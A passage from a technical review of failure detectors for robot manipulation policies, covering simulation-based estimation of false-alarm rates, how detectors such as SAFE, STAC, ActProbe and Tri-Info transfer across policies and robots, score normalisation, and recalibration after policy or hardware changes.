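The second term corrects the simulator's bias. If the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions in the simulated set, the estimate is correct on average even when the simulator is poor. The method also provides a confidence interval that is valid for small samples. In the experiments, though, most of the extra simulated objects came from a separate collection, so the random-sampling assumption held only approximately.

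With 60 paired trials, the simulator saved more than 25% of the real trials for the diffusion policy and more than 20% for π0 with four starting positions. It saved none with the three easier positions, where paired results were uncorrelated.

Nobody appears to have applied this to a failure detector, but a developer could use it to check a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the robot succeeds but the detector raises an alarm in 12% of 1,000 simulated rollouts. The developer repeats 40 of them on the real robot, and this happens in 6 of the real rollouts (15%) and 4 of their simulated versions (10%). The corrected estimate is 12% + 15% − 10% = 17% of all real rollouts. If the real success rate is 80%, the false-alarm rate among successful rollouts is about 17/80, or 21%. The calculation has to start from all rollouts, not only successful ones, because the robot may succeed in simulation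 and fail in the real repeat, or the reverse.

Simulated rollouts might replace only a few real ones. If false alarms are equally common in simulation and reality, the correction makes the estimate more precise than real data alone only when false alarms in paired real and simulated rollouts have a correlation above 0.5. The simulator would have to predict which rollouts cause false alarms, which is harder than matching the overall false-alarm rate.

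*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses the same kind of correction to choose a threshold. Its easily collected data are unlabelled examples with model-predicted labels, not simulated rollouts. Before trying either approach on a robot, a developer could run the same task in simulation and in the real world and compare the peak scores of successful rollouts. About 20 successes from each would be enough to reveal a large shift.

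## Does a detector carry over to another robot, camera setup or policy?

A detector usually carries over only in part. A developer who replaces the policy normally has to retrain any detector that uses the policy's internal features. A detector that uses only the robot's actions will still run, but its scores may be on a different scale, and on some robots they are higher in successful rollouts than in failed ones. In one experiment, a detector trained in simulation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on a different, real robot, but the researchers did not report how often it raised false alarms there.

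### Internal features belong to one policy

Many detectors can't run on a different policy, because a network trained on vectors of one size can't accept vectors of another. In SimplerEnv, *SAFE* trains and tests separate detectors for the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. It leaves open how well detectors transfer between embodiments or from simulation to reality.

Two policies can also produce vectors of the same size with different meanings. Podolinsky and colleagues give VLA-TuG 6,144 numbers per step, from layer 18 of π0.5 or layer 16 of GR00T. A detector trained on one VLA would run on the other's features, but the 500th number need not represent the same thing in both.

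*Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a transfer between two closely related policies. SAFE was trained on π0's rollouts in LIBERO-10 and applied to π0.5's rollouts in the same suite. Its ROC-AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.95 for a SAFE detector trained on π0.5. With the threshold carried over from π0, the transferred detector's balanced accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level.

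### Action scores have no common scale

Every robot policy outputs actions, so a detector based on them avoids this problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use two such measurements. One is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of two successive action chunks. The other is the magnitude of the current chunk, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared numbers. Both depend on details that have nothing to do with failure:

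- **Units:** Switching from metres to millimetres multiplies a squared difference by a million.
- **Control rate:** If each action is a displacement and the controller runs five times as fast, the same motion needs actions a fifth as large, and their squared differences are 25 times smaller.
- **Chunk length:** A chunk of 50 actions has about 2.2 times the magnitude of a chunk of 10 actions of the same size.
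- **Number of joints:** The two-armed robot of Ward and colleagues takes 41 numbers per action, while many single arms take seven. If the numbers were equally large on average, its chunks would have 2.4 times the magnitude.

The scale of a detector's score can change even when the robot stays the same. In the experiments in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), the small VLA SmolVLA planned every 2.5 seconds and π0 every 1.25 seconds on the same type of arm. A running sum like STAC's would add up twice as many terms for π0 in the same time.

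*ActProbe* tests its detector on another policy and on another robot. Using only the first quarter of each rollout, a detector trained on GR00T's simulated household tasks had a ROC-AUC of 0.58 to 0.70 on π0.5, depending on the type of task. A detector trained on π0.5 reached 0.74 on unseen tasks, so part of the signal carried over.

The second test moved the detectors from a simulated Franka arm to a real Unitree humanoid, with a threshold set from simulated successes and a 15% target. A detector was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed trial or raised none in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 6 of 12 trials with a pear and 5 of 12 with a milk carton, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP and 0 and 1 for STAC-Single.

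*ActProbe* presents this as successful transfer, but on each task, either always raising an alarm or never raising one would have been correct at least as often as ActProbe. In any 12 trials, one of these two rules must be correct at least six times. The paper doesn't give the number of successful trials, so we can't tell whether ActProbe's errors were false alarms or missed failures.

### How Tri-Info computes its score

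Yang and colleagues designed their detector, also called Tri-Info, for transfer between policies and robots. It measures how strongly the robot's states and actions depend on one another, in five steps:

1. Take two vectors from inside the policy at each step, one for what it observes and one for the action it is about to output. Compress each to seven numbers with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it.
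2. Collect these numbers for the 30 most recent steps.
3. Estimate the three quantities below from this window.
4. Feed each quantity into its own small recurrent network, which outputs a probability of failure. Training uses one label per rollout, as in SAFE.
5. Average the three probabilities and compare the result with a threshold that varies over the rollout.

The first quantity is the entropy of the actions, H(A_t), which measures how widely recent actions are spread. Tri-Info estimates it from the distance between each action and its fifth-nearest neighbour. The other two are mutual information, defined as

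I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

The mutual information I(X; Y) is zero if X and Y are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. I(A_t; A_(t+1)) measures how much an action reveals about the next one. I(S_t, S_(t+1); A_t) measures how much the change from one state to the next reveals about the action in between. To estimate mutual information, Tri-Info finds each point's fifth-nearest neighbour in X and Y together, then counts the points that are at least as close as that neighbour in X alone and in Y alone. If X and Y are independent, many points that are close in one are far apart in the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is low.

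Mutual information suits transfer because it doesn't depend on units. Multiplying all seven action numbers by 10 raises their entropy by 7 × ln 10, or about 16 nats, but leaves their mutual information unchanged. The VAE makes entropy less sensitive to units by giving the compressed numbers a roughly standard scale. The estimates are still crude, since each comes from about 30 consecutive, correlated steps. Yang and colleagues consider the absolute values meaningless and rely on how the estimates change during a rollout.

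They also examined 60 failures, 20 of each of three kinds. The entropy of the robot's actions fell when it froze and rose when it drifted away from its goal. When it acted as if it held an object it had failed to grasp, its actions became less closely related to changes in state. The mutual information between successive actions fell in all three cases.

This may explain which quantities transfer best. Entropy alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on the original system but 0.60 on average over two transfers. Mutual information between successive actions gave 0.84 on the original system and 0.77 on transfer, and all three quantities together gave 0.88 and 0.87. Adding five similar quantities lowered the balanced accuracy on transfer to 0.74.

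### Results on new policies and a real arm

The table shows ROC-AUC and then balanced accuracy for three transfers, with balanced accuracy averaged over ten points in the rollout. "Trained STAC" feeds STAC's score into the same kind of recurrent network that Tri-Info uses, and "compressed SAFE" uses the VAE's seven numbers. ACT is a smaller policy than π0.5, and its features have a different size, so ordinary SAFE can't run on it.

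| Transfer | Tri-Info | Trained STAC | STAC | SAFE | Compressed SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 to π0.5, both in LIBERO | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.80 | 0.41, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.50 | 0.74, 0.81 |
| π0.5 in LIBERO to π0.5 on a real ALOHA arm | 0.81, 0.70 | 0.77, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.49 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.53 |
| π0.5 in LIBERO to ACT on a real ALOHA arm | 0.89, 0.82 | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.27, 0.33 | – | 0.79, 0.58 |

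The last transfer changed the policy, the robot, the action format and the images at once. Tri-Info had the highest balanced accuracy there, but trained STAC ranked the rollouts better. The test used 120 rollouts of one task, placing a cup on a plate, and half of them failed. The other real-robot test had only 60 rollouts. Tri-Info's balanced accuracy 60% of the way through those rollouts was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.79).

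Compression accounts for part of the success. In the second transfer, the same kind of network reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, above Tri-Info's 0.70, when its input was the average change between successive actions, computed on the VAE's compressed numbers. Without compression, its accuracy was at chance. In the third transfer, it was at chance with or without compression.

Yang and colleagues kept Tri-Info's networks, normalisation and threshold unchanged from the original system. They retrained only the VAE, using unlabelled rollouts from the new system, including the test rollouts. A developer following this procedure would need a batch of rollouts from the new robot before using the detector.

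Yang and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for these transfers. A balanced accuracy of 0.82 means the detection rate was on average 64 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, so the average false-alarm rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 36%. In the second transfer, it could have been as high as 60%.

In a separate test of the threshold, on a system the paper doesn't name, the false-alarm rates were 9%, 26% and 42% for targets of 1%, 5% and 10%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they calibrated on successful rollouts they had also used to train the networks, and they treat α only as a way to adjust sensitivity. The paper also describes setting the threshold separately at each point in the rollout, which gives a successful rollout many chances to cross it. SAFE's band avoids this by reducing each rollout to one number.

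The extra length of failed rollouts, which run to the time limit in LIBERO, may have inflated some of the balanced accuracies. Yang and colleagues cut all rollouts to the length of the shortest success before computing ROC-AUC, but they mention no such cut for balanced accuracy. In the first transfer, trained STAC had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 but a ROC-AUC of 0.52, close to chance.

### When failures score lower than successes

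The detectors in the table broke down in two ways. Compressed SAFE ranked rollouts well in the second transfer, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53 because its scores had shifted. A new threshold could fix most of this. STAC ranked them poorly in the third transfer, where its ROC-AUC of 0.27 means that a random failure scored above a random success only 27% of the time.

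A score can reverse like this when the new robot fails in a different way. STAC works if failing robots move erratically, but a robot that freezes or repeats the same useless grasp may have more consistent plans than one that succeeds by making many small corrections. Yang and colleagues don't investigate why STAC's score reversed, so this is only a possible explanation.

Moving the threshold can't fix a reversed score. Suppose the peak scores of successes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failures have the same spread but a mean of −0.87, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.27. A threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate would catch 2% of failures. Lowering it until half the successes raise an alarm would catch 19% of failures. Conformal calibration on the new robot would keep the false-alarm rate on target, but the detector would still flag a larger share of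 successes than of failures at every threshold.

Raising an alarm for unusually low scores instead would catch 34% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. But the developer needs labelled failures to discover the reversal, and a low-score alarm would miss erratic failures. A trained network can respond to more complicated patterns than "higher is worse", which may be why trained STAC had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 in the same transfer.

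About 20 failures and 20 successes are usually enough to reveal a reversal this strong. A score unrelated to failure would typically have an ROC-AUC within 0.09 of 0.5 on such a sample.

### Normalising scores for each robot

If failure moves a score in the same direction on every robot, a developer can normalize the score on each robot by subtracting the mean for successful runs on that robot and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes differences in units and offsets, but it doesn't correct differences in timing. For example, a 30-step window covers 1.5 seconds at 20 steps per second but 0.6 seconds at 50.

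The mean and standard deviation should come from successes on the new robot. Using all its rollouts would avoid the need for labels, but the mean and standard deviation would then depend on how often the policy fails. In the earlier example with normally distributed peaks, successes have a mean of 0 and failures a mean of 2, and a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate catches 76% of failures. Suppose 10% of rollouts fail on the old robot and 60% on the new one, while the score distributions for successes and for failures stay the same. Normalising by all rollouts would raise the threshold from 1.28 to 2.50 and reduce the share of failures caught to 31%.

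Another option is to train and calibrate on several robots. A formal guarantee for a new robot would require treating each robot as one data point, as the earlier method does with tasks, so a 10% target would need at least nine calibration robots.

### After a policy update or a hardware change

How much a developer has to redo depends on what changed.

| Change | Main risk | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
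| Moved camera or worn gripper | Scores shift, and ranking may get worse | Check the ranking, then reset the threshold |
| New weights for the same policy | Internal features change meaning | Refit at least the detector's last layer, then reset the threshold |
| New type of policy | Features change size, or planning changes pace | Retrain or rescale the detector, then reset the threshold |
| New robot | All of these, plus new kinds of failure | Check the direction of the score first, then proceed as for a new policy |

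Some policy updates reduce a detector's accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 once on 120 expert demonstrations and once on the same demonstrations plus 30 clumsy ones by inexperienced operators. A detector trained on the first policy had a balanced accuracy of 0.716 on the second, compared with 0.728 for a detector trained on the second policy's rollouts.

Jadhav and colleagues found less transfer on real SO-101 arms. They trained detectors on 10 rollouts of one task, then switched to another task or policy version. The ROC-AUC within each task, averaged over four VLAs, fell from 0.62 to 0.54. For π0 it did not fall, but it started at only 0.58. Only 2 of the 40 switches changed the policy's weights without changing the task, so the experiment can't show which change caused the drop.

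To adapt the detector after a switch, Jadhav and colleagues refit its last layer after every rollout, using the rollout's outcome and a penalty that keeps the new weights close to the original ones. This raised the average ROC-AUC after a switch to 0.66, compared with 0.61 for a detector trained from scratch on the new rollouts. Refitting didn't help in the first ten rollouts, but by rollouts 21 to 30 the ROC-AUC was 0.71, against 0.51 without it. They could not measure false-alarm rates on the real arms because each run had only five calibration rollouts.

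They also simulated hardware changes by moving the camera 2 to 5 cm, reducing the friction of the gripper's fingers or weakening the robot's movements. After the camera moved, refitting improved ROC-AUC by about 0.07 on two of five test suites and made almost no difference on the other three. Across all the simulated changes, including new lighting and object colours, SAFE's fixed threshold gave false-alarm rates of 8% to 23%, depending on the suite, compared with a target of 10%.

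An adjustable threshold based on adaptive conformal inference kept the false-alarm rate closer to the target, at 8% to 9%, when it was updated only after successful rollouts. On one suite, Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating it after every rollout. Alarms on failures then pushed the threshold up, and the detector caught 29% of failures instead of 94%. Even when updated only after successes, the threshold gave false-alarm rates of 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together.

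When a policy changes constantly, as in reinforcement learning, a developer can automate retraining and recalibration. *ActProbe* retrains its detector from scratch after every policy update and sets the threshold slightly above the 95th percentile of scores from recent successes. It keeps 200 older rollouts in the training data so that the detector still has enough failures to learn from once the policy rarely fails.

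Failures are harder to collect on a physical robot. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) doesn't need them. It uses only successful demonstrations to train simple linear models that estimate task progress from π0.5's features. The detector then checks for departures from the expected progress, and its results match or exceed SAFE's. Developers who fine-tune a policy on new demonstrations could refit such a detector on the same recordings.

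Detectors that learn from failures may also learn less from each failure on a real robot than from one in simulation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports ROC-AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60 for one type of detector on two real-robot tasks with π0.5. With equally few rollouts of OpenVLA in LIBERO, the median was 0.86 to 1.00. In the simulator, about 65% of the frames in a failed rollout came after the failure began, because the rollout continued to the time limit. On the real robot, the operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9% to 14% of the frames, or about two seconds, showed the failure. Letting failed attempts run longer where it is safe would provide more frames that show failure, but a detector that depends on those later frames will raise its alarm later.
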